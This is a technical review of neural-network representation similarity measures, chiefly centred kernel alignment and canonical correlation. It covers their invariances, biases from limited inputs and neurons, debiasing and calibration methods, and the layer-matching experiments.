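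The remaining gap may reflect how differently the network arranges familiar and new inputs. If training and test data come from the same source, leaving a training point out of the hulls should make it about as hard to classify as a test point. But the network has still trained on that point and its label, which can move its activations closer to others of its class.

The CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation. From the first layer to the fourth, accuracy on the left-out training points rose from 56.4% to 62.3%, while accuracy on test points fell from 52.2% to 49.4%. The gap between the two tripled, from 4.2 to 12.9 points. On the other three datasets the gap hardly changed with depth, even on FOS-CS-5, where the network's own gap was 20.3 points.

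With one network per dataset, we can't separate the effect of overfitting from differences between the datasets. A better test would train many networks on the same data, make some overfit more than others, and check whether the hull gap ranks them correctly. Even then, a predictor of generalization has to work without labelled test data, but computing the hull gap requires it, and with that data we could already measure the network's generalization gap directly.

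## Did centred kernel alignment repair the faults of canonical correlation?

Canonical correlation gave the toy networks a perfect score, but with so few inputs the score was uninformative. Kornblith and colleagues proved in 2019 that every measure with the same invariance has this problem. They instead proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA), which ignores rotation and uniform scaling but responds to other linear changes. CKA fixed the problem and did far better than canonical correlation in their main test, but it has other weaknesses.

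### The wide-layer theorem

By the theorem, a measure that is unchanged by every invertible linear map of a layer's activations can't distinguish between any two layers of the same width whose activation matrices have rank n, the number of inputs. A layer's activation matrix can have rank n only if the layer has at least n neurons.

The proof takes a few lines. Let X and Y be two such matrices, with n rows and p columns.

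1. Add p − n rows to X to make a square, invertible matrix X′. Do the same to Y to make Y′.
2. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′. This matrix is invertible, and X′A = Y′.
3. The first n rows of that equation say that XA = Y.
4. For any third layer Z, the measure s therefore gives s(Y, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(X, Z).

If the third layer is X itself, the theorem implies that X is as similar to Y as it is to itself, even if Y contains random numbers. Centring lowers the maximum rank to n − 1, so the problem then starts at n − 1 neurons. The toy networks are at this limit, with two neurons and three inputs.

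Using more inputs would solve the problem for a narrow layer. But some convolutional layers have more neurons than there are images in the training set, and Kornblith and colleagues find it unnatural for a comparison to need more data than training did.

### Should a measure ignore scale?

The theorem is a practical objection, and it doesn't show that the invariance is wrong when inputs are plentiful. To argue that, Kornblith and colleagues claim that the relative scale of directions carries information. They point out that scale affects gradient descent, and that distances between activations are similar across trained networks and useful in practice. Style transfer, for example, repaints a photograph in the style of a painting by matching activations inside an image network. If a measure ignores scale, two networks that share only their largest components get the same score as two that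 share only their smallest.

Raghu and colleagues' argument for canonical correlation, that the next layer can undo any invertible linear map, counts against CKA. It is strongest for the rescaling of single neurons, because the next layer of a ReLU network can compensate and leave the output unchanged. Network C's earlier change, from s and 10r to 10s and r, could be a rescaling of this kind, but it gave a CKA of only 0.02. With a factor of 2 instead of 10, CKA would be only 0.47.

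Yamins and Nayebi argue that the choice of measure matters little for networks that solve sufficiently hard tasks, because such networks must agree neuron by neuron. In ReLU networks, however, their theorem matches neurons only up to a fixed multiple, and CKA depends on those multiples. Training may well keep the multiples similar, but this needs to be tested on real networks.

### How CKA works

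CKA compares two tables of similarities between inputs. After centring the columns of X and Y, we compute XXᵀ and YYᵀ, whose entries are the dot products between each pair of inputs. CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two tables, with each treated as one long list of numbers. It equals

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The formula works because multiplying matching entries of the two input tables and adding the products gives the same total as squaring the dot product of every neuron in X with every neuron in Y and adding those. The score lies between 0 and 1.

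In the toy pair, each centred neuron has a dot product of 2/3 with itself and 1/3 with the other neuron in its network. The dot products between neurons in different networks are −1/3 and −2/3. The squared entries add up to 10/9 in each of the three dot-product matrices, so CKA is (10/9)/(10/9) = 1.

Canonical correlation gave the same score, but CKA could have given a lower one. If we double h1 in network A, its CKA with network B falls to 0.91, while its canonical correlations remain at 1. A two-neuron layer that varied almost entirely along A's smaller component would have a CKA of about 0.32 with A.

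Linear CKA is the same formula as the RV coefficient, which Robert and Escoufier published in 1976. The kernel version replaces the dot product with another measure of similarity between inputs, usually the RBF kernel, which decreases with distance at a rate set by a bandwidth. A small bandwidth makes the score depend mostly on close neighbours. Kornblith and colleagues found that the linear and RBF versions gave similar results in most experiments, and most later work uses the linear one.

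### CCA weighted by variance

To see how CKA relates to canonical correlation, let uᵢ be the pattern of activity along the ith principal component of X, scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ be proportional to that component's variance. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same for Y, and let p be the number of neurons in the narrower layer. Then

mean squared canonical correlation = Σ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / p,

CKA = Σ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²),

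where the sums in the numerators run over all pairs of components. CKA therefore weights each pair by the product of the two variances. If the layers are equally wide and we whiten them first, so that all variances are equal, the two formulas give the same number. Kornblith and colleagues also show that a penalised form of CCA, suitably normalised, moves from one to the other as the penalty grows from zero to infinity.

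SVCCA and PWCCA also give less weight to directions with little variance, but CKA does so without a cut-off and gives the same score whichever network comes first. In the earlier example, network C has neurons 10s and r, network D has 10s and t, and network E has s and 10t. Canonical correlation gave C the same score with D as with E. CKA gives 0.9999 for C and D, and 0.01 for C and E.

CKA is also closely related to Laakso and Cottrell's measure, which compares the distances between inputs directly. Squaring those distances, centring the resulting table by both rows and columns, and multiplying it by −½ gives the table of centred dot products that CKA compares.

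A CKA of exactly 1 means that the two centred tables are proportional. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) prove in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that when two tables of dot products are identical, a linear map that preserves distances takes one set of activations to the other. Scores below 1 are much harder to interpret because they don't show which inputs or directions disagree.

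### Finding the corresponding layer

Kornblith and colleagues tested whether the measures could identify corresponding layers. They trained ten convolutional networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. For each layer of one network, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another, and counted how often the two layers were at the same depth. They repeated the test on ten transformers trained to translate English into German. Each transformer encoder had 12 sublayers, and the researchers recorded activations at four points in each sublayer, so the table gives the lowest and highest of the four results.

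| Measure | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4% | 85.3% to 94.9% |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6% | 87.8% to 95.3% |
| SVCCA, mean | 9.9% | 75.9% to 89.5% |
| SVCCA, mean square | 15.1% | 84.7% to 90.8% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0% to 96.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9% to 83.7% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6% to 95.6% |
| RBF CKA, medium bandwidth | 99.1% | 89.1% to 98.1% |

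The convolutional networks had nine layers apart from the output layer, so guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. PWCCA did no better. Mean CCA did much worse, so it consistently favoured the wrong layers. Kornblith and colleagues tried other cut-offs for SVCCA, and none helped.

The transformer results make it harder to attribute CCA's failure in convolutional networks to its invariance alone. Mean squared CCA did better than linear CKA at three of the four recording points in the transformers, although it ignores every invertible linear map there too. If each grid position counts as a neuron, the first convolutional layer has 16,384 neurons and the last has 64, and wide layers agree more by chance. The transformer layers all had the same width, and the test used 75,804 tokens (words or pieces of words) as inputs. Wide layers and too few images probably caused much of CCA's failure in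 the convolutional networks.

Normalisation also matters a great deal. The numerator of CKA alone identified the right convolutional layer only 22.2% of the time. Without the denominator, a layer with large activations scores highly with almost every other layer.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, repeated the test on ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers, all trained on CIFAR-10.

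| Measure | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Procrustes distance | 19.2% | 18.3% |
| Linear CKA | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Error of the best affine map | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Connecting layer trained on the task | 35.3% | 10.0% |

A ResNet-18 has eight blocks and the transformer has twelve, so PWCCA's results are again exactly what guessing would give. Procrustes distance rotates one cloud of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. Like CKA, it ignores rotation, but it did far worse, possibly because Balogh and Jelasity define it without normalising the scale of the activations.

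Even CKA matched layers incorrectly about two thirds of the time on the vision transformers. Earlier work had found that layers resemble one another more in vision transformers than in convolutional networks, and similar layers are hard to tell apart. The low score may therefore reflect real similarity between the layers. But some improvement seems possible, at least in language models, since *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* reports that comparing dictionaries of activation patterns works better than CKA or SVCCA on a similar layer-matching task.

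### What the test assumes

The test depends on the assumption that corresponding layers are the most alike. This is reasonable for networks with the same design and training data, but one network could still complete a step of the computation a layer earlier than another, and a good measure would then fail the test.

A poor measure could also pass the test. Suppose a measure depends only on how unevenly a layer's variance is spread over its principal components. If that unevenness changes steadily with depth, the measure could find the right layer every time without checking whether the two networks treat any particular input alike. Shuffling the inputs to one network wouldn't change its scores. CKA does compare the networks input by input, but the test doesn't require this. The test also checks only which score is highest, so it can't show whether a CKA of 0.8 means that two layers are very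 similar or only slightly similar.

There is less reason to expect measures of what a layer can be used for to pick out the corresponding layer. The method in the last row of the table above, which Csiszárik and colleagues used to join two networks, matched a layer with itself in only 64% of cases within a single ResNet-18. Balogh and Jelasity argue that the trained connection produces activations unlike any the receiving network normally gets, and that these happen to give the right answers. This weakens the earlier evidence that middle layers are interchangeable. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) runs the layer test relative to a chosen family of small changes to the input, making explicit that the result depends on the purpose of the comparison.

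Still, CKA's 99.3% is hard to explain unless the networks share some structure that is specific to each depth. They can share such structure even if, as Wang and colleagues found, their middle layers have almost no matching neurons. Kornblith and colleagues found that two networks mainly shared the directions with the most variance, which were far fewer than the neurons. In the last layer before the output, which had 64 neurons, the shared part had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes.

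### A few large directions

CKA multiplies variances, so a direction with ten times the variance of another in both networks counts a hundred times as much. Suppose two layers share one direction with a standard deviation of 10, and each has 50 further directions with a standard deviation of 1 that are unrelated to the other layer. These 50 directions hold a third of each layer's variance, but CKA is still 0.995.

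Language models have neurons that could cause this. *LastOPD* (2026) measured the average activation size of each channel in five models and found that the largest was 32 to 83 times the median. If a channel's variation is also 32 times as large, it outweighs 4,000 ordinary, uncorrelated channels combined by more than 200 to 1. If the channel is large but nearly constant, centring removes most of it. To deal with this uncertainty, *LastOPD* also computes CKA without the largest 1% of channels, a check that takes little extra computation and that other studies could copy.

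Measures based on each input's nearest neighbours depend less on the largest directions, and they don't always agree with CKA. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026), which compares vision and language models, found that the two kinds of measure could rank models differently, and gives the language model BLOOM-560M as an example. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. Two models can put all the distances between inputs in the same order, and therefore agree on every input's neighbours, but still fail a CKA criterion because one model stretches long distances more than short ones.

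Noise can lower CKA, whereas a large shared direction can raise it. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) compares a set of activations with a copy that has strong, irrelevant noise added across many neurons. If the activations have k dimensions and there are P inputs, CKA falls to at most roughly √(k/P). For 10 dimensions and 10,000 inputs that is about 0.03, even though the noisy copy still contains everything in the clean one.

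### One input in ten thousand

A single unusual input can also dominate the score. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compare a layer with a copy of itself in which some of the inputs have moved a distance c in one direction. As c grows, linear CKA approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/v × √D.

Here ρ is the share of inputs that stay in place, m is their average position in the centred original, and v is the average squared length of the activations. D is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which estimates how many dimensions the layer uses.

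The formula also covers a single input that moves away from all the others, because only the inputs' relative positions matter after centring. If there are 10,000 inputs, D = 25, and the outlier started at a typical distance from the centre, the limit is 5/9,999, or 0.0005. The altered table of similarities then shows little except that one input differs from the rest.

Davari and colleagues tested CKA on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 by moving some of its activations and comparing the result with the original. They had to move a single image's activations a long way to get a low score, but a much shorter move was enough for a whole class. They chose directions that didn't cross the boundaries between classes, so one linear classifier could still label both the original and the moved activations with over 90% accuracy, even though CKA soon fell almost to zero.

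They also tested artificial data made of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions, each containing 10,000 points. When they moved one cube away from the other, CKA quickly fell below 0.2, and the formula gives a limit of about 0.11. The RBF version also fell, except at a small bandwidth, where it responds only to close neighbours. That setting is less useful for other reasons, and it found the right convolutional layer only 80.6% of the time in Kornblith and colleagues' test.

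CKA's sensitivity to moving a whole class is partly intended, because moving a class far away changes the geometry, and a measure that ignored this would ignore scale, as CCA does. The outlier result is harder to defend, because few researchers would want one image to outweigh 9,999 others. This sensitivity to outliers has also affected published findings. Davari and colleagues report that researchers had used CKA to find large blocks of very similar layers in wide and deep networks, and that later work traced these blocks to a few dominant inputs with shared characteristics.

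*Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) uses a distance instead of a cosine. It divides each centred table by its number of neurons, subtracts one table from the other, and measures the size of the difference. Unlike CKA, this distance obeys the triangle inequality, so if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. But multiplying one network's activations by a constant changes the distance, and high-variance directions and outliers still contribute most to it.

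### Changing the score on purpose

Davari and colleagues also trained networks to have whatever CKA scores they wanted. They took a trained network and trained it further to keep its outputs the same while bringing the CKA between each pair of its layers closer to a chosen target. The original network had an accuracy of 85.9%.

| Target | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| First and last layers as similar as possible | 85.4% |
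| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5% |
| All layers as different as possible | 85.4% |

They could even make the grid of scores resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot, with accuracies of about 85.5% and 85.7%. In wide ResNet-34s, they replaced the usual pattern of scores with that of a narrow network, and accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points. In the network whose layers they had made similar, part of one class had moved far away from everything else, as in their theorem, although the training had not specified this method.

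These experiments show that CKA scores and a network's behaviour don't determine each other. They don't show that ordinary training produces misleading scores, because ordinary training has no CKA target. Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never encounter the problematic changes. They urge more caution when nobody knows how a model was trained, as with many downloaded models, and recommend using several measures together.

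The risk is greater when CKA becomes part of the training objective. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes language models trained to have low CKA with one another, in the hope that they would learn different things. Their activations became dissimilar, but their predictions stayed much the same. The gradients of the prediction task, which show how changing the activations would improve each model's predictions, also remained similar.

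A similar problem could arise in checks for copied models. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) lists several methods that use CKA to test whether one language model derives from another. Someone trying to hide a copy could presumably lower its score with the kind of training Davari and colleagues used. Unrelated models could also be mistaken for copies, because their CKA can be high when there are few inputs.

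### When the inputs are already alike

Two networks can also get a high CKA score because of similarities among the inputs. If two photographs are nearly identical, almost any early layer will give them similar activations, whether or not the network has learned anything. Cui, Kumar and colleagues demonstrated this on the first layer of a ResNet-18, using 20 images from CIFAR-10, in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022). They made two random networks by adding large amounts of noise to a trained network's weights. The CKA between the random networks was 0.99, compared with 0.95 between a network trained on ImageNet and a version of it fine-tuned on CIFAR-10.

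To fix this, they build a third table of the similarities between the raw inputs. They find the multiple of this table that best fits each layer's table, subtract it, correct the result to remove negative eigenvalues, and compute CKA on what remains. The score fell to 0.43 for the random networks and 0.72 for the trained pair. Part of the original 0.99 may be small-sample bias, since it came from only twenty images, but the problem also appeared in a larger experiment on the CIFAR-10 test set.

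In that experiment, Cui and colleagues compared an ImageNet network with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and checked whether each pair scored higher than pairs of random networks. In the third and fourth blocks, every pair passed this test with the corrected version of CKA, and none did with ordinary CKA. Neither version worked in the later blocks. The researchers suggest that the networks really differ there because the datasets contain different classes.

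The correction matters most for comparisons across datasets. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual model separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian. They expected it to change more for languages less like English, which had the most text in its original training data. The rank correlation between ordinary CKA and language similarity was −0.23, the opposite sign to what they expected, but it rose to 0.72 after the correction. With only four languages, the exact figures mean little, but the change of sign fits their explanation, since each comparison used text in a different language.

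When all the networks see the same data, the correction makes much less difference. In a repeat of the layer test on five ResNet-18s, both versions of CKA matched every layer with its counterpart, on average over the networks. Cui and colleagues therefore consider ordinary CKA suitable for comparing networks that differ only in their starting weights or design. They also note that researchers in some neuroscience studies want to measure the similarity of the inputs as well, so removing it would be a mistake.

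## How many inputs and neurons does a trustworthy score need?

Canonical correlation gives almost any two layers a perfect score once each has as many neurons as there are inputs. Scores for unrelated layers start to rise well before that point. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) has the same problem to a lesser degree.

### What unrelated layers score

Suppose X and Y each have n inputs and p neurons, and their entries are independent random numbers from a normal distribution. After centring, each neuron's activation vector lies in a space of n − 1 dimensions, and the neurons of X span a p-dimensional subspace of it. On average, a fraction p/(n − 1) of a random direction's squared length lies in that subspace. The sum of the squared canonical correlations is the sum of this fraction over p orthogonal directions that span Y, so their expected mean is p/(n − 1).

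For CKA, the numerator adds up the squared dot products between all p² pairs of neurons from different layers. If the activations have a variance of 1, each pair contributes about n by chance. The denominator contains about p² chance pairs too, but also the p neurons paired with themselves, which contribute about n² each. The expected score is therefore roughly p²n/(p²n + pn²), or p/(p + n). With 1,001 inputs, these formulas give:

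| Neurons in each layer | Mean squared canonical correlation | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 250 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 750 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 0.80 |

Layers that do share something also score too high. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* analyses layers in which each neuron correlates equally strongly with one counterpart in the other layer. It proves that, for a fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 as the layers widen, however weak that correlation is. In this setup, with p neurons per layer and n inputs, the expected score is about (p + cn)/(p + n), where c is the CKA with unlimited inputs. If c is 0.25, the expected score with 1,000 neurons and 1,000 inputs is about 0.63.

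Real neurons correlate with others in their layer, which lowers CKA's chance level. For correlated neurons, the same calculation replaces p with the participation ratio D, the estimate of how many dimensions a layer uses. A layer of 4,096 neurons with D = 25 has a chance level of only about 0.02 on 1,000 inputs. These correlations don't lower the chance level for canonical correlation, because whitening gives every direction equal weight. To keep the chance level at 0.05, CKA needs about 19D inputs (475 for D = 25), and the mean squared canonical correlation needs about 20p (10,000 for 500 neurons).

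*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* tests other measures on random data too. PWCCA approaches its maximum once the layers have about as many neurons (p) as inputs (n), while SVCCA hardly changes with width if it keeps a small, fixed number of directions. Mean canonical correlation peaks when p is close to n and then falls, probably because it averages over p correlations, of which at most n − 1 can differ from zero. The mean can therefore be moderate even when a perfect match is forced. Representational similarity analysis, which correlates distances between different inputs, stays near zero at every width. Laakso and Cottrell's measure should have the same advantage.

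### Removing the diagonal

In CKA, the diagonal of each similarity table holds the dot product of each input's response with itself. These entries are large in any layer. In a very wide random layer, the responses to different inputs are nearly at right angles, so the off-diagonal entries are small by comparison and two unrelated tables look alike.

Debiased CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues added in an updated version of their paper, leaves the diagonal out:

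1. Compute each layer's table of dot products and set the diagonal to zero.
2. From every other entry, subtract its row total and its column total, each divided by n − 2, and add the table's total divided by (n − 1)(n − 2).
3. Take the cosine between the two resulting tables, as in ordinary CKA.

The score can now be negative, and for unrelated layers it should be close to zero. In the toy pair, the second step turns every entry into zero, so debiased CKA is undefined, which is better than the uninformative perfect score from ordinary CKA.

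Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, showed how much this matters for brain data, where inputs are scarce. They first compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 neurons with others that had between 10 and 250,000 neurons. For layers of different widths p and q, they quote an approximation for ordinary CKA:

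√(p/(p + n + 1)) × √(q/(q + n + 1)).

By this formula, the score should rise from about 0.07 to 0.71 over their range. It would approach 1 only if both matrices had far more neurons than inputs. Debiased CKA stayed near zero throughout.

They then compared two image networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with recordings of brain activity from people looking at photographs. Three people had viewed 720 of the images in a brain scanner. Another three had viewed 1,854 images during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields. Each comparison used the recordings in their proper order, the recordings with the images shuffled, and random numbers.

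Ordinary CKA gave high scores to the random numbers. It scored the brain scans only slightly higher in the correct order than in the shuffled one, and it scored the MEG data the same in both. Debiased CKA was zero for random and shuffled data and slightly positive for the scans in the correct order. It also recovered the known pattern that early visual areas resemble early network layers and later areas resemble later ones. It detected no similarity in the MEG data, though Murphy and colleagues think it might with less noisy recordings.

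The size of a brain region alone can distort such comparisons. The primary visual cortex had 997 voxels on average, while a face-selective region in the left hemisphere had 112. If both contained independent noise, the larger region would have about twice the smaller one's CKA with any network layer, according to the formula.

Ordinary CKA gives different scores for shuffled brain recordings and random numbers. Murphy and colleagues suggest that this is because it picks up a general structure of brain responses, but the participation ratio offers a simpler explanation. Shuffling the images keeps the correlations between voxels, so the recordings still have fewer effective dimensions than random numbers do, and their chance level is lower.

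### When neurons are missing

Recording too few neurons has the opposite effect. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, kept the inputs fixed and found that both CKA and canonical correlation are too low on average when researchers record only a sample of a large population.

In a small sample of neurons, each principal component mixes several components of the full population. The large components still resemble the originals fairly well, but the small ones lose almost all resemblance. By a rough calculation, if p neurons are sampled randomly from a population with participation ratio D, the CKA between the sample and the population is about √(p/(p + D)). For D = 25, that is 0.67 with 20 neurons and 0.89 with 100.

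This is consistent with the inflation described above. Kang and colleagues try to recover the score that the full population of neurons would give on the same inputs, and that score may itself be too high because the inputs are few.

Recording only some of a brain's neurons can also change which model looks most like it. In a simulation with 200 inputs, one model shared mainly the brain's three largest components and another shared mainly the next three. The second model was more similar to the full population, but the first scored higher when only 30 neurons were sampled. The measure was a version of SVCCA that keeps ten components, so it gave large and small components equal weight and lost more of the small ones when neurons were missing.

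To correct for this, Kang and colleagues assume that the population's variances follow a power law and estimate its steepness from the sample. They then use random matrix theory to predict how far the sample's components have mixed, and optimise to find the population overlaps that best explain the observed ones. When they compared two identical simulated populations, the corrected score was close to the true value of 1 with only about 20 neurons.

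They also applied the method to 20 of 103 neurons recorded in V2, an early visual area of the monkey brain, and got higher similarities for every model. This result is weaker support for the method, because the method is designed to raise scores that sampling has lowered. The simulated data followed the power law that the method assumes, but real populations may not.

### Sampling inputs and neurons together

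Debiased CKA corrects its numerator and denominator separately, but a ratio of two unbiased estimates is generally still biased. *Centered Kernel Distance* proves that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. The squared distance between the two centred tables has an unbiased estimator, which averages over combinations of inputs and neurons and skips every term that would compare an input or a neuron with itself.

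The paper also bounds the error from sampling n inputs and p and q neurons. Let ε = 1/n + 1/p + 1/q. The variance of the estimated squared distance is then at most a constant times

(squared distance × ε) + ε².

With 1,000 inputs and 100 neurons from each system, ε is 0.021. Ten times as many inputs would lower it only to 0.0201, while ten times as many neurons would lower it to 0.003. The paper therefore recommends using about as many neurons as inputs. The error shrinks at the same rate however complex the inputs are, so natural images don't need exponentially more samples than simpler stimuli.

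The researchers tested this on random networks, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, and recordings from three visual areas in each of two monkeys. When they ranked the distances between four networks and the six recordings, using roughly equal numbers of images and neurons worked about as well as, or better than, using ten times as many of just one of the two.

This advice fits brains better than artificial networks. The theory treats the recorded neurons as a random sample from a larger population, but researchers can usually record every neuron in an artificial layer. If they want to compare two particular layers that they have recorded in full, only the inputs are a sample, and more inputs always help.

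### Do large models converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models become more alike as they grow more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. Comparing models on a limited number of inputs could produce the same trend. More capable models tend to be wider, which raises the similarity score expected by chance. They also tend to be deeper, so researchers who report the best match among all pairs of layers have more pairs in which to find a high score.

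*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrects for both by shuffling. It keeps one model's activations in place, shuffles the order of the inputs in the other's, and recomputes the score at least 200 times. If s is the real score and τ is the level that about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is

(s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

A CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20. In a search over layers, each round applies the same shuffle to every layer and keeps the best match, so the threshold accounts for the search. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still inflates the result.

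The researchers repeated the original test with 1,024 image-caption pairs and 204 pairs of vision and language models. The number of neurons ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models. The measures in the last two rows count how many of an input's nearest neighbours two models share.

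| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Shared neighbours, nearest 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbours, nearest 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Two networks share few nearest neighbours by chance, and the chance level doesn't depend on width. If each input's 10 nearest neighbours are drawn from 1,023 other inputs, about 1% will match by chance. The paper concludes that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry, and calls this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

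All 204 pairs of vision and language models scored significantly above their shuffled baselines, so the results don't show that the two kinds of model are unrelated. They do show that much of the growth in CKA with capability came from width and depth. How much growth remains is less certain, because a correlation of 0.45 is not zero and the pairs involve only 12 language models. The debiased CKA result is the clearest evidence against a trend in the geometry.

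The trend in shared neighbours may not be reliable either. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* cites a 2026 finding by Koepke and colleagues that this kind of alignment drops markedly in larger samples and that the trend does not appear in newer models. We should expect some drop, because agreeing on the nearest 10 inputs is harder out of a million than out of a thousand.

### Noisy captions and noisy training data

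A caption describes only part of an image, and another person would write a different one. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* treats this variation as measurement noise. If the noise in captions is unrelated to any noise in the images, then

observed CKA = corrected CKA × image reliability × text reliability.

A reliability of 1 means that a model responds to a scene the same way whichever caption or video frames it receives. Two captions per scene are enough to estimate text reliability, because anything the model's responses to both captions have in common must come from the scene.

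The study compared the vision model DINOv2-g with 16 language models on 3,200 photographs with five captions each and 5,000 video clips with 20 captions each. These are some of the results for the clips:

| Language model | CKA, one caption | Text reliability | Corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 (22 million parameters) | 0.268 | 0.577 | 0.516 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.171 | 0.350 | 0.546 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.139 | 0.295 | 0.524 |
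| BLOOM-7B1 | 0.075 | 0.240 | 0.350 |

MiniLM-L6, a small model trained to give similar sentences similar representations, ranks first on single captions because it responds consistently to different wordings. It loses that lead after the correction. Reliability can also create a trend with model size. From the smallest to the largest Pythia model, CKA on the clips fell from 0.196 to 0.171, while the corrected value stayed at about 0.55.

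The correction passed its test on the clips. It used two captions to predict the CKA that the researchers observed after averaging 6, 12 or 18 other captions, with a mean error of at most 0.004. On the photographs the errors were small (0.009 to 0.014), but the error bars extended past the limit of 0.03 set in advance, so the correction failed that test by the study's own criterion. The correction is also unusable when reliability is very low. In one early layer of the smallest Pythia model, it turned a CKA of 0.004 into 0.919, which the researchers say should not be interpreted.

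Networks given the same image file have no such noise between them, but noise in their training data can still make them differ. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) studied pairs of identical networks trained on separate noisy datasets. The sample size in their title is the number of training examples, not the number of inputs used for the comparison.

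For a simple linear network, they derived the correlation between the two hidden representations. Let α be the number of training examples per input dimension, and let S be the ratio of signal to noise in the training targets. If α is above 1, the correlation is

S / (S + 1/(α − 1)).

With S = 5, the correlation is 0.98 for α = 10, 0.83 for α = 2 and 0.33 for α = 1.1. It reaches zero at α = 1, where the network has just enough freedom to fit its training examples exactly, including their noise. With even fewer examples, the correlation rises to 0.36 at α = 0.5 and then falls again.

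Umar and Laio measured alignment by how well neighbours in one network predict distances in the other, and chose not to use CKA. The choice hardly matters in the linear case, because each hidden layer varies along a single direction and linear CKA is the square of the correlation. They found a similar dip in ReLU networks and in convolutional networks trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10, and random errors in the training labels lowered alignment further. A low score can therefore be a correct measurement of two networks that fitted different noise, and adding test inputs would not raise it.

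### Checks for a new comparison

A shuffled baseline is the most widely useful check, because it works for any measure and takes little time. For linear CKA, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an older graphics card. The shuffle has to keep dependent inputs together. For example, if a convolutional layer's grid positions count as separate inputs, researchers should shuffle whole images, because neighbouring positions are not independent. A shuffled baseline doesn't correct for similarity that both networks inherit from the inputs, so an untrained network is a useful second baseline.

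The debiased version of CKA should be the default because it needs no extra data and closely matched the shuffling correction in simulations. It doesn't correct for a search over layers or for missing neurons.

The usual bootstrap for error bars draws inputs at random with replacement, so some appear more than once. Debiased CKA then treats the copies as different inputs that happen to match perfectly, which brings back the error that removing the diagonal was meant to fix. In tests for *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, this inflated the estimates behind the score by up to about 180%. Giving repeated inputs a larger weight and ignoring comparisons between copies kept the error below 2%. If the neurons are also a sample, *Centered Kernel Distance* recommends resampling both inputs and neurons, except when the distance is close to zero, where the bootstrap is unreliable and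 a shuffling test is safer.

Finally, researchers should report n and p with each score, and preferably the participation ratio, so that readers can work out the chance level. For convolutional layers, they should also state whether grid positions count as inputs or as neurons. Researchers who have no more data can recompute the score on random halves of the inputs. If it rises noticeably, the full set was probably too small.

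## Do similar activations mean similar behaviour?

A similarity measure is hard to check because there is no independent record of how alike two trained networks are. The layer-identification test avoids this problem by assuming that layers at the same depth correspond, but it doesn't show whether the scores relate to the networks' behaviour. A more direct check is to compare the scores with observable behaviour, such as accuracy on a new task.

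Ding, Denain and Steinhardt took this approach in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), borrowing two terms from statistics. A measure is sensitive if it responds to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific if it doesn't respond to changes that make no difference. They tested CKA, several versions of canonical correlation, and an older method, orthogonal Procrustes distance.

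### Orthogonal Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance is the difference that remains after the best rotation of one layer onto the other. Let X and Y be centred activation matrices of the same width, each scaled so that its squared entries add up to 1. (If one layer is narrower, we can add columns of zeros.) The squared distance is

d² = minimum of ‖XR − Y‖² over all rotations R = 2 − 2 × (sum of the singular values of XᵀY).

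The squared distance, d², lies between 0 and 2. Reflections count as rotations, so the distance between the toy networks is 0. Doubling h1 in network A raises d² to 0.08.

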